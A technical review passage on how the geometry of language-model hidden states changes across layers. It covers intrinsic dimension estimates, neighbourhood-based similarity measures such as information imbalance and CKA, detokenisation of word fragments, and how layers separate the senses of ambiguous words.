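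Cheng and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the sentence from a hidden state. One probe was trained to identify which of 1,000 words occurred in the sentence. Its accuracy dropped greatly after the first few layers, particularly while dimension was rising, and partly recovered after the peak. Probes that detected swapped words or implausible sentences were at or near their most accurate within the peak. The researchers conclude that the peak layers encode more abstract information, and that word identity becomes more prominent again as the model gets closer to predicting the next token.

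The first probe mostly tests how well the last hidden state records earlier words, because its target word can be anywhere in the sentence. The drop in its accuracy therefore does not by itself show that tokens lose their identity, or their irregular neighbourhoods with it. The last word's identity can remain prominent. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, built samples from Wikipedia text in which each noun appeared as the last word in several contexts. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, almost all of a hidden state's nearest neighbours came from contexts ending in the same noun. In the most varied samples, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the final layers, still far above chance.

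### Where the profiles agree and disagree

Mabrok measured about 1,800 hidden states per layer in small and large versions of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, using every position in passages from WikiText-103. The TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers at 19.2 to 22.1, far below the 768 to 2,048 coordinates in the models' vectors. The Levina–Bickel estimator gave peaks of 23 to 30 and final-layer values of 11 to 17.

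The two methods tracked each other closely from layer 1 onward but disagreed at layer 0, where the Levina–Bickel figures were inflated. Mabrok takes this contrast as support for treating the hidden states, but not the embeddings, as smooth. The disagreement has simpler explanations. Quemy found that short embedding vectors inflate the same kind of estimate. Repeated tokens in running text also distort the estimates. Pythia adds no position vector to its embeddings, so every occurrence of "the" has the same vector at layer 0. The distance between these copies is zero, which makes ratios of distances meaningless. After the first layer, context has separated most of the copies, so the estimates can become more stable even if no singularity has disappeared.

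Other studies also find that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) reports this peak in every model tested, using TwoNN on 100-word sequences. Osman and colleagues found it in Qwen3-8B at scales from the 8th and 16th neighbours up to the 256th and 512th.

The position of the peak is less consistent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, found it in the middle-to-deep layers of two models with 3.4 and 8 billion parameters, later than in most of the models Cheng and colleagues studied. Profiles can also differ between studies of the same model. The 2024 study found a clear peak in OPT-6.7B, but Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni had earlier described the model's profile as "quite flat" for most datasets in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*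 (2023). The earlier study used a different estimator, other datasets, and hidden states taken after normalisation, any of which could explain the difference.

The profile also depends on which vectors researchers measure. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), Joshi, Bhatt and Modi studied 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. The dimension of the MLP's output rose to a peak and then fell, while that of the residual stream changed more gradually. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) also finds that MLP outputs have their highest dimensions in the middle layers of six models. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which counts the straight directions that account for most of the variation. These peaks describe only the MLP's updates, but the neighbourhoods of hidden states depend on the whole residual stream.

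In some models, intrinsic dimension peaks a second time near the last layer. Cheng and colleagues saw a smaller second peak in most of their models, and one as high as the first in OLMo. Osman and colleagues show that a late peak can result from how the sample was built. Suppose a sample has 10,000 hidden states, and GRIDE compares the 32nd and 64th neighbours. If the sample contains 25 nouns in 400 contexts each, both neighbours usually end in the same noun as the starting point, so the estimate describes how one noun varies with context. If it contains 1,000 nouns in 10 contexts each, both neighbours must end in other nouns, so the estimate describes how different nouns are arranged.

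Between these cases, at about 156 nouns, the nearer neighbour can still end in the same noun while the farther one begins to fall outside the group. Samples near this point showed a sharp extra peak in the last layers, where the groups start to mix. Osman and colleagues call this peak an artefact. They did not test whether the same effect occurs in ordinary text, but it might contribute to late peaks there, since common words appear hundreds of times and rare ones only once.

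Schulte and Rügamer argue that the common estimators do not track the true dimension of neural representations. Changes in the estimates from layer to layer may still reflect real changes in the distances between hidden states, but the dimension of an underlying surface need not have changed.

### What one number per layer can hide

GPT-2's 68 irregular tokens make up 0.14 per cent of its vocabulary. If every token were equally common, about 14 sequences in a sample of 10,000 would end in one of them, which is too few to affect the estimate much. If GPT-2's other 50,189 tokens had dimension 20 and the 68 had dimension 1, an extreme difference, TwoNN would give about 19.5 for the whole vocabulary. If the 68 had dimension 40, it would give 20.01.

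The recommended form of TwoNN makes such tokens even harder to detect. A few very large ratios can distort the fit, so Facco and colleagues discard the 10% of points with the largest ratios, and Wang and colleagues do the same. Tokens with unusually low dimension tend to have large ratios, so they are among the most likely to be discarded.

A single figure can also be one that fits no part of the cloud. If half the points lie on lines and half lie in 20-dimensional regions, the TwoNN formula gives

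d = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/20) = 1.9

which is far from 20 and describes neither half well. Joshi and colleagues explicitly assume a single manifold and leave Hidalgo, a method for data that lie on several manifolds, to future work. This assumption rules out a stratified space from the start.

A single estimate of intrinsic dimension for a whole vocabulary can hide large differences between tokens. Quemy applied the Levina–Bickel estimator to GPT-2's token embeddings and got a dimension of 15 for the whole vocabulary, using five neighbours per token. With 20 neighbours and a separate estimate for each token, the median was 52, and 22 per cent of tokens were above 300. When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors, the median fell to 24 and no token was above 300.

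Even a correct average would not show whether singularities persist. Suppose the hidden states at one layer lie on two flat sheets that cross along a line. The table lists four changes that could occur by a later layer.

| Change by the later layer | Average dimension | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| The sheets flatten along the line where they cross, leaving two crossing lines | falls from 2 to 1 | persists |
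| Both sheets flatten onto the same line | falls from 2 to 1 | disappears |
| Context adds variation in a new direction, independent of position on the sheets | rises from 2 to 3 | persists |
| Context scatters the points until they fill the space around the sheets | rises from 2 to 3 | disappears |

Changes in dimension are therefore no evidence that attention has smoothed the token subspace in the early layers, where dimension rises, or that singularities have collapsed in later layers, where it falls. The average dimension can also change while the number of irregular tokens stays about the same, as happened when Quemy removed the short vectors from GPT-2's embedding matrix and reran Robinson and colleagues' test. Quemy compared two sets of tokens in one layer, but the same thing could happen between layers.

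Mabrok's curvature measurements have a similar limitation. The published profiles show the median and the middle half of the points at each layer, so a few sharply bent neighbourhoods would not change them.

### Estimates for individual tokens

The Levina–Bickel estimator can give every point its own dimension. If r_j is the distance to the j-th neighbour of a point x, then

d(x) = (k − 1) / Σ log(r_k / r_j)

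where the sum runs over the first k − 1 neighbours. Researchers usually average these values over the whole cloud, but keeping them separate would show whether a token such as "ember" differs from its neighbours at each layer, and whether the same tokens stand out at several layers.

Some studies already work with individual tokens. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) takes the 1,200 nearest neighbours of each token's embedding and uses PCA to count the directions that account for 95 per cent of their variation. In GPT-2 Medium, tokens with low dimension tend to have neighbours with related meanings. *Less is More* (2025) instead builds neighbourhoods from the hidden states of tokens in running text, which makes local estimates possible at any layer. With this method, a common token gets many estimates, one for each occurrence, while a rare fragment such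 as "uddled" may get none. Running every token in the vocabulary through the model after the same prefix would avoid this imbalance.

Individual estimates are much noisier than averages. With 20 neighbours, random variation alone gives each estimate a typical error of about a quarter of its value. If every GPT-2 token had dimension 20, roughly 200 would still appear to have dimension 40 or more. That is about three times the number of irregular tokens, so a list of extreme values at one layer would mean little unless compared with what chance alone would produce. Real data may add further errors. *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Tempczyk et al., 2026) shows that methods that work well on simple manifolds can fail on harder test cases.

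A local dimension alone does not identify a singularity. Where two lines cross, the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the radius, just as it does elsewhere on the lines. Robinson and colleagues' test looks for a change in slope as the radius grows. A similar check at later layers would need several estimates for each token, for instance from its 16th, 64th and 256th neighbours. Suppose the estimate for "Xan" rose with distance in the embedding matrix, and again at layer 10 after many different prefixes. If both rises were larger than chance or uneven density could explain, they would be direct evidence that the token's irregularity persists.

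## How far tokens keep their neighbours from layer to layer

A set of hidden states can keep the same intrinsic dimension while every point in it gets new neighbours. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* shows that the nearest neighbours of "56" in an embedding matrix include "57", "58", "54" and "55". Twenty layers later, its nearest neighbour might still be a number, or a word that plays the same role in a sentence. Several studies measure how much neighbours change between layers, mostly by comparing whole texts or the tokens within one document.

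### Neighbourhood overlap and information imbalance

Neighbourhood overlap is the share of a point's k nearest neighbours that are the same in two layers, averaged over all points. It is 1 if every point keeps all its neighbours. If the two layers are unrelated, it is about k/(N − 1), where N is the number of points.

Information imbalance looks only at the nearest neighbour but takes account of how far away it ends up:

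Δ(A → B) = (2/N²) · Σ r_B(i, nearest neighbour of i in A)

Here r_B(i, j) is the rank of j among the neighbours of i in layer B, with the nearest ranked 1. The score is 2/N if every nearest neighbour stays nearest, and averages 1 if the layers are unrelated. *DADApy*, which describes software for such analyses, notes that both measures need only the distances between points.

For example, suppose five tokens lie on a line and a layer folds the line at zero, which an MLP with one hidden unit can do.

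| Token | Position before | Position after | Two nearest before | Two nearest after | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −6 | B, C | E, B | 1 |
| B | −4 | −4 | A, C | E, A | 1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | D, B | D, B | 2 |
| D | 1.5 | −1.5 | C, E | C, B | 1 |
| E | 5.5 | −5.5 | D, C | A, B | 0 |

The tokens keep 5 of their 10 neighbours, so the overlap for k = 2 is 0.5. After the fold, their original nearest neighbours have ranks 2, 2, 1, 1 and 3. These add up to 9, so the imbalance from the first layer to the second is 2 × 9/25 = 0.72. In the other direction, the new nearest neighbours had ranks 4, 4, 1, 1 and 4 before the fold, which gives an imbalance of 1.12. With only five points, the lowest possible imbalance is 0.4.

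The two directions of comparison give different scores because the fold leaves close tokens fairly close but also brings together tokens that started far apart. Folding therefore produces a high score from the later layer back to the earlier one. But a high score doesn't prove that a layer folded anything, since flattening a direction or adding new variation from context has the same effect.

### Why CKA can miss changes of neighbour

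Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for comparing network layers in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compares two whole clouds at once. Let X and Y hold the hidden states at two layers, with one row per token and the average row subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either cloud, or scaling it equally in all directions, leaves the score unchanged.

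*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains that high-variance directions dominate CKA because it sums squared singular values. Suppose 10,000 tokens form two equal groups, at +10 and −10 along one direction, and also scatter at random with a variance of 1 in each of 50 other directions. A layer keeps the two groups but replaces the scatter with unrelated scatter. The CKA between the two layers is about 10,000/10,050, or 0.995. Yet each token's ten nearest neighbours are now a random selection from the 4,999 other tokens in its group, so their expected overlap with the original ten is only 0.2%.

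A low CKA doesn't show that neighbours have changed, either. In the folding example, CKA is 0.02 although half the neighbours stay the same. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that CKA can come close to zero even when two representations rank all distances in the same order. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that researchers have given layers almost any CKA score they chose while hardly changing what the network does.

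One can make CKA more local by replacing its inner products with a kernel that gives weight only to close pairs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that a kernel of width 0.4 still partly reflected the global arrangement, and used 0.2 instead.

### Whole texts change neighbours

Cheng and colleagues measured information imbalance on the 20-token sequences from their study of dimension. In Llama, OPT and Pythia, the imbalance from each layer back to the first layer peaks at about the same depth as intrinsic dimension. Sequences that are nearest neighbours at the dimension peak are therefore far apart in the input layer. Mistral has a similar rise and plateau, but OLMo's pattern is less clear.

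Much of this change probably comes from context. At the input, two sequences are close mainly if they end in similar tokens, but by the middle layers their earlier tokens matter too. The result therefore describes how texts become similar, and it would be much the same whether or not the cusp near "ember" persisted when the prefix was held fixed.

The change also partly reverses. After the peak, the imbalance from the first layer to the current one falls in all five models, so sequences that started as neighbours move closer together again in rank. A token that lost its original neighbours in the middle layers may regain some of them near the output.

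Cheng and colleagues also counted how many consecutive later layers each layer predicts with an imbalance of at most 0.1, and found that this number dips at the dimension peak. This threshold is loose, since with 10,000 sequences it allows the nearest neighbour in one layer to have an average rank of 500 in the other. They found no interpretable pattern when they used neighbourhood overlap for the same comparisons, but linear CKA broadly agreed with the imbalance.

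Overlap had worked better in an earlier study of proteins and images. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, compared consecutive transformer layers, representing each protein or image by the average of its token vectors. In the protein models, the overlap was about 0.5 through the first 40 per cent of the layers, then rose above 0.9 in the larger models. In the image models, it rose from about 0.7 to 0.9. Both kinds of model rearranged neighbours again in the last layers.

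Even an overlap of 0.9 between consecutive layers allows a large change over many layers. If each layer replaced a random tenth of a token's neighbours and none returned, the token would keep only about 12 per cent of its original neighbours after 20 layers.

The turnover of neighbours between layers in language models is far from random. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) passed 2,048 web texts through 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer. For one text about ice climbing, layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B had no neighbours in common. But seven of the ten neighbours at layer 10 also appeared at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and six of the ten at layer 30 also appeared at Gemma's layer 40. Two random lists of ten would have about 0.05 texts in common on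 average. Many of the neighbours at the shallower layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, but they found no such surface feature at the deeper layers.

For every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths had more similar token neighbours than other pairs of layers did. Independently trained models therefore change a token's neighbours in similar ways from layer to layer, which suggests that the changes depend more on the text and the prediction task than on chance differences in training.

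### Tokens by part of speech

Results for last tokens from many texts may not apply to the tokens within one text. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that shuffling a prompt raises the dimension of its token cloud, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found for last tokens across sequences.

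Vallisa and colleagues studied the tokens within single documents. They used two encoders (ModernBERT and bigbird-roberta-large), in which each position can attend to earlier and later text, and two decoders (Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B), in which it can attend only to earlier text. They ran these models on 539 English documents from the Pile, each 1,000 to 1,500 words long, with an average of 1,218 word representations per document. They used a program to tag each token's part of speech, and analysed nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, proper nouns, determiners, pronouns and adpositions (words such as "in" and "of").

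For a part of speech p, their version of information imbalance is

Δ_p(A → B) = average of r_B(i, nearest neighbour of i in A) over tokens i of type p, divided by N/2

The nearest neighbour can be any token in the document. If a determiner such as "the" is closest to other determiners in one layer and to a noun in another, the score reflects the change. Vallisa and colleagues used the score to compare every layer with the first and last layers, and also estimated intrinsic dimension for each part of speech.

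In the encoders, the imbalance back to the first layer rises almost immediately and then changes little. In the decoders it rises gradually, so a token's neighbours at the input remain informative through more layers. Vallisa and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, since an encoder can use the whole document from the start, while a decoder builds up context from the left.

Function words (determiners, pronouns and adpositions) also differ between the two families. Their neighbourhoods stay the most predictive of the first layer in the encoders, but are the least predictive in the decoders' intermediate layers. Vallisa and colleagues suggest that a decoder can relate a determiner to its noun only after processing the noun, which comes later in the sentence. This can't explain changes in the determiner's own state, because a decoder never passes information from the noun back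 to the determiner. The state at "the" may instead move towards the states at other positions where the model expects a similar next word.

Proper nouns have consistently low imbalance, so their neighbourhoods stay fairly stable. Vallisa and colleagues attribute this to the meaning of names, since a name refers to the same person or place whatever the sentence says about it. Repetition may also contribute, because a document often uses the same name many times in related contexts, which would help the name's occurrences stay together.

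In all four models, the dimensions of the different parts of speech converge in the last layers. Two groups can have the same dimension in entirely separate regions, so this convergence doesn't mean that nouns and determiners end up with similar neighbours. It also doesn't mean that they lose their neighbours to the same extent.

Vallisa and colleagues tested how much these measurements reveal about individual tokens. They recorded the dimension and neighbour ranks of 10,000 tokens at every layer and trained a simple classifier on the results. The table gives its accuracy at separating function words from content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, excluding proper nouns). In the control, they shuffled each token's measurements.

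| Model | Dimension and neighbour ranks | Neighbour ranks only | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.814 | 0.785 | 0.667 |
| bigbird-roberta-large | 0.811 | 0.676 | 0.615 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.799 | 0.603 | 0.616 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.804 | 0.726 | 0.608 |
| All four combined | 0.878 | 0.830 | 0.593 |

Neighbour changes clearly carry grammatical information in Llama and ModernBERT. In Gemma, neighbour ranks alone do no better than the control at this task, although they help identify specific parts of speech (0.283 against 0.182). A single token's neighbour history is therefore informative but noisy, so a test of whether "Xan" changes neighbours in an unusual way would need many repetitions.

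A separate experiment with the two encoders suggests what the new neighbourhoods reflect. Vallisa and colleagues averaged the states of function words in each of 928 medical abstracts and used the averages to predict the abstract's specialty. Function words started far behind content words but nearly caught up around layer 19, as words like "the" took on information about the topic. The improvement coincided with changes in their neighbourhoods.

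These results all start from the first layer of states for one document, where many of the neighbours of "the" are other occurrences of "the". They therefore do not show how much of the vocabulary's original arrangement survives. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) makes a more direct comparison by finding the input token closest in direction to each hidden state. From layer 8 onward, the closest token no longer helps interpret the state. But this could happen even if the states kept the same neighbours, because adding the same large vector to every hidden state would move them all away from the embeddings without changing the distances between them.

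### Zigzag persistence

Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, followed groups of neighbours through all the layers of a model. At each layer, they linked every point to its four nearest neighbours and filled in any triangle whose three corners were all linked. Four points linked in a ring, with no link across it, enclose a hole.

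Between each pair of adjacent layers, zigzag persistence inserts a graph containing only the links and filled triangles that both layers share. A hole persists if it survives in this shared graph and in the next layer. It dies if a link in the ring around it disappears and no other points complete the loop, or if a new link across the ring creates two triangles that fill it. The method is called "zigzag" because the sequence alternates between shrinking to the shared graph and growing into the next layer.

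They applied it to the last tokens of 8,000 prompts from a collection of film-review sentences, split into subsets of 500. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia, each with 32 layers and about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They describe four phases:

- In the early layers, many holes form and soon disappear, so prompts change neighbours quickly.
- In the middle layers, new holes are the most likely to last, which indicates stable relations between prompts.
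- From the middle to the late layers, the model makes relatively few short-lived adjustments, and many of the older holes remain.
- In the last two or three layers, many new holes form and old ones disappear as the model prepares its output.

These phases resemble the pattern that Valeriani and colleagues found in protein and image models. Gardinazzi and colleagues also removed blocks of five adjacent layers and tested the models on Winogrande, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning. Removing early layers brought performance close to chance, removing layers after the middle had little effect, and removing the last layers lowered performance again. The layers that rearrange neighbours most therefore tend to be the ones whose removal lowers performance most.

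A hole in one of these graphs is different from a singularity. With only four links per point, many unfilled rings would appear even if the prompts came from a smooth sheet. Gardinazzi and colleagues chose four links because that number produced the most holes. Two crossing lines, meanwhile, form a singularity but enclose no hole. The births and deaths of holes therefore help show when the rearrangement happens, but they cannot show whether a cusp or crossing has survived it.

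### Transformers and state-space models

A state-space model such as Mamba has no attention and instead carries information forward through the text in a running summary of fixed size. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compares Mamba-1.4B with the transformer Pythia-1.4B, which splits text into the same tokens. The comparison uses 10,000 tokens from educational web text and each token's ten nearest neighbours by direction.

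Pythia's and Mamba's neighbourhoods overlapped heavily at corresponding depths, and both changed substantially from layer to layer. The overlap had almost reached its peak by training step 5,000, about 4 per cent of the way through Pythia's training. Mamba has no attention, so attention is not necessary for this kind of reorganisation. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the MLP, because Mamba also mixes information between positions. Repeated words may account for some of the overlap, since both models are likely to place occurrences of the same word together.

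The overall shapes of the clouds differ much more. Transformer states vary mainly along one direction, while Mamba's spread more evenly. In Jamba2, which combines both kinds of layer, attention layers increase the dominance of the leading direction and the Mamba layers that follow reduce it. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz rescaled the states to remove such differences before calculating CKA, but by that score the models still differed markedly on general text. The score was much higher for tokens that expressed a single type of fact, such as a person's occupation. A global score and the neighbours of individual tokens can therefore lead to opposite conclusions in trained models, as in the example with two groups.

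### What neighbours reveal about irregular tokens

A layer can change tokens' neighbours without removing a singularity. Suppose tokens lie along two crossing lines and a layer shuffles their positions at random. Almost every token gets new neighbours, but the lines still cross, so the singularity persists. The token that was at the crossing has probably moved to one of the arms, and another has taken its place.

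A token can keep all its neighbours through a layer and still change from regular to irregular, or the reverse. Suppose tokens are evenly spaced along a straight line, and a layer changes every distance r to √(1 − e^(−r²)), which is always possible with enough dimensions. Larger distances stay larger, so every token keeps its neighbours in the same order. The log-log slope was 1 everywhere before the change. It is now 1.07 between points originally at distances 0.25 and 0.5, and 3.15 between those originally at 1 and 2. A token that was regular now has the rise in slope that counts against a fibre bundle. Reversing the change would make an irregular token regular, also without changing its neighbours.

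Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared vision models with language models. Neighbourhood overlap was higher than chance for every k they tried, but CKA with a very narrow kernel showed no significant agreement. They conclude that the models agree on which points are close but not on how close they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* cautions that the contrast between the overlap and CKA trends may depend partly on how Gröger et al. calibrated the scores.

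Robinson and colleagues' test would give the same result for a token from one layer to the next if the token kept the same neighbours throughout the test's range of radii and all their distances changed by the same factor. Checking this requires many more neighbours than these studies use. Information imbalance uses only the nearest neighbour. Wolfram and Schein compare the nearest ten, as do Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, but Robinson and colleagues' 2024 regression for Mistral starts at the 150th.

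## What happens to word fragments, ambiguous words and under-trained tokens

Averages over thousands of tokens can hide what happens to a few dozen irregular ones. Researchers have looked more closely at three kinds of token that might have odd neighbourhoods: word fragments, words with several meanings, and tokens that a model hardly saw in training. Robinson and colleagues suspect that word fragments and ambiguous words cause irregularities in the embedding matrix. Vocabularies contain thousands of each, so the great majority must have passed the smoothness tests.

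### Word fragments

Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means anything like the whole word, so the model has to put the word together itself, a process researchers call detokenisation. A model that processes text from left to right can finish detokenisation only at the last piece.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the current token or one near it. At the last piece of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens drops sharply in the early layers, but there is no such drop at earlier pieces. The researchers scored this "erasure" by how much probability the probes lose between layers 1 and 9, and used the score to find word-like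 units in 500 Wikipedia articles. In Llama-2-7B, 44.9 per cent of the sequences they found were multi-token words or names, but the method recovered less than 2 per cent of all the multi-token words present. Erasure here means only that linear probes identify the tokens less accurately. By Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, different last tokens almost surely still have different hidden states, so the model has re-encoded the fragment's identity and not strictly lost it.

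In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied what the hidden state of a word's last piece comes to represent. They split single-token words into two or more pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and looked for the input embedding that best matched the last piece's hidden state. In Llama2-7B, the best match was often the intact word from layer 8 onward, and in more than 80 per cent of cases at layer 15. By contrast, the study of token perturbations mentioned earlier found that the closest input token stops being informative from layer 8. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own, so the researchers inserted the last piece's hidden state into a word-repetition prompt and checked whether the model produced the word. This worked for 64 per cent of words with states from layers 5 to 7, but failed at every layer for 22.6 per cent.

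In one experiment, they made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words, then used the four nearest neighbours of each last piece's hidden state to classify it as part of a word or a nonword. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89 per cent at layer 13. It reached only 61 per cent when they used the second-to-last piece instead. By the middle layers, a fragment's neighbours depend heavily on whether it completes a word, which cannot be determined from its own embedding.

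Attention and the MLP both help combine the pieces of a split word. Kaplan and colleagues found that the last piece attends strongly to the piece before it in the first two or three layers, and very little after that. The MLP then adds updates that resemble the whole word. Removing only those updates, which affected about 5 per cent of layers, cut recovery of the word from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing random updates made little difference.

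*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced the combining of word fragments to specific blocks by comparing splits that succeed with splits that fail. In Llama2-7B, "po" plus "or" reaches a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the intact "poor" near the output, but "err" plus "or" reaches only 0.48 with "error". When a successful and a failed split had the same last piece, copying the attention output of layer 1 (counting from 0) from the successful split into the failed one closed 53 per cent of the gap. When they shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output made almost no difference, but copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53 per cent.

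The residual stream holds 80 per cent of the information the model needs by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. These layers are earlier than Kaplan and colleagues' because the information can be present well before the state resembles the word's embedding. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested. The process took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, such as Mistral and Pythia, and 5 to 10 in models with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds signs of the process in GPT-2's first attention layer using only the model's weights. Busigin and Pinter could only test words that also exist as single tokens, so words the tokenizer normally splits might behave differently.

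In the one-step map, a fragment's neighbourhood therefore probably changes early and depends on the prefix. After "po", the candidate "or" completes a word, while most of its neighbours in the embedding matrix do not, so the MLP may separate "or" from them. It is less likely to do so after a prefix that no candidate can complete. Fragments that open a word, such as GPT-2's irregular tokens "perpet" and "subsequ", have no earlier piece to combine with. This reasoning does not establish whether a singularity persists for either kind of fragment.

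Kaplan and colleagues also came close to comparing whole vocabularies. They ran every token through Llama2-7B on its own and fitted an orthogonal map, a rotation or reflection, from the hidden states at a layer to the input embeddings. Orthogonal maps preserve all distances, so a perfect fit would mean that the layer had kept the whole arrangement of tokens intact, including its irregularities. They used the maps to create embeddings for multi-token words and trained two small corrections on top. The enlarged model predicted WikiText-103 almost as accurately as the original (0.519 against 0.522). The map therefore captures something useful about the arrangement, but it needed correcting, and a good overall fit could still be poor around a few tokens.

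### Singularities and multiple meanings

The idea that ambiguity creates singularities comes from *Topology of Word Embeddings* (Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius, 2020). The vector for "mole" should lie close to those for "birthmark" and "counterspy", which should be far from each other. Jakubowski and colleagues imagine a smooth space with one point for every meaning. An embedding that allows only one vector per word has to glue the meanings of "mole" together at a single point, which they call pinching. The surroundings of that point look like several balls joined at their centres. Removing the point splits them into one piece per meaning, whereas removing an ordinary point from a space of two or more dimensions leaves its surroundings in one piece.

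To estimate the number of pieces, they defined a score called topological polysemy:

1. Scale all word vectors to length 1.
2. Take a word's n nearest neighbours, leaving out the word itself.
3. Keep only the direction from the word to each neighbour, which gives n points on a sphere.
4. Link points at growing distances, and record the distance at which each separate group merges with another.
5. Add up these distances and halve the total.

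The score was tested on fastText vectors, which give each word one vector whatever its context. With a neighbourhood size of n = 50, its correlation with the number of meanings was 0.424 for 100 ambiguous words with hand-labelled meanings and 0.085 for 62,049 words in the dictionary database WordNet. The score therefore accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in the first set and less than 1 per cent in the second. The best neighbourhood size also differs between the two sets. With n = 10, the first correlation vanishes, but the one with WordNet rises to 0.122. The score has almost no correlation with word frequency, so frequency does not explain the result.

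A more basic difficulty is that the score measures how spread out the directions are, not how many groups they form. The total in step 5 is half the length of the shortest network that links all the directions. "House" scores 29.0 with 50 neighbours, so its 49 links have an average length of 1.18, which puts linked directions about 72 degrees apart. If its neighbours formed four tight groups, with links of 0.2 inside groups and 1.4 between them, the score would be only about 7. The correlation shows that ambiguous words tend to have more scattered neighbours, but it does not show that their neighbourhoods are pinched. Jakubowski and colleagues also clustered the neighbours directly and used the clusters to sort occurrences of the 100 words by meaning. This came second among the methods they compared, but their best version used 5,000 neighbours, too many to count as a local neighbourhood.

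They expected the effect to be weaker in models that adjust vectors to context. A language model's embedding matrix still has one vector per token, though, so the argument applies to it. Robinson and colleagues point out that "affect" and "monitor", which fail their fibre-bundle tests, have more than one use. But "donor", "Malaysian" and "laughable" fail too, and many common words are ambiguous, so a few examples are weak evidence without a comparison group. The test is also poorly suited to finding a simple pinch, because pieces of equal dimension that meet at a token, like two crossing lines, don't change the log-log slope there.

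### How layers separate senses

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the hidden states of a word in pairs of sentences that use it in different senses. The table gives the cosine distance between the two states for words with unrelated meanings (means for GPT-2, medians for the other models).

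| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The senses are furthest apart in the middle layers and then move partly back together, but the model's next-word predictions keep diverging to the final layer. When the researchers swapped late hidden states between the two sentences, about 95 per cent of the top ten predictions followed the swapped state. The late states therefore still encode the difference between the senses, even though they are closer by cosine distance than the states in the middle layers.

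Some of the example sentences weaken the case that the results reflect meaning. In "The bank of the river was muddy", a left-to-right model computes the state at "bank" before it processes the clue, "river". In the example for the swapping experiment, the two sentences are identical up to and including "bank", so the states there must also be identical, and swapping them could have no effect. A control with reordered sentences gave much smaller distances in Llama (0.22 in the middle layers), so word order alone does not explain the results, but differences in the preceding words might.

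Other measurements also show context gaining influence with depth. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) scores how much more the similarity of hidden states depends on a word's identity than on its sense. In GPT-2 the score falls from 0.735 at layer 0 to 0.290 at layer 11, with a small rise around layers 8 and 9. In Pythia-12B it falls from 0.913 to 0.516 within five layers, and in LLaMA-2-13B from 0.911 to 0.406. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses networks that break hidden states into simpler features, and finds that these features distinguish senses better from about layer 6. In GPT-2's fourth layer, attention output separates senses better than MLP output does.

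Whether this separation removes a singularity depends on which points we compare. Suppose the embedding of "bank" joins a sheet of financial words to a sheet of river words. Across many texts, its hidden states form two clouds, one near each sheet, so the sheets no longer meet at a single point. If every context settled the meaning, the set of hidden states could be smooth there. But some contexts, such as "They walked past the", leave the meaning ambiguous, and others only make one meaning more likely, so their hidden states may form a thin bridge between the clouds. Such a bridge would have a singular point where it meets each sheet, so the singularity would have spread over the contexts in which the meaning is uncertain.

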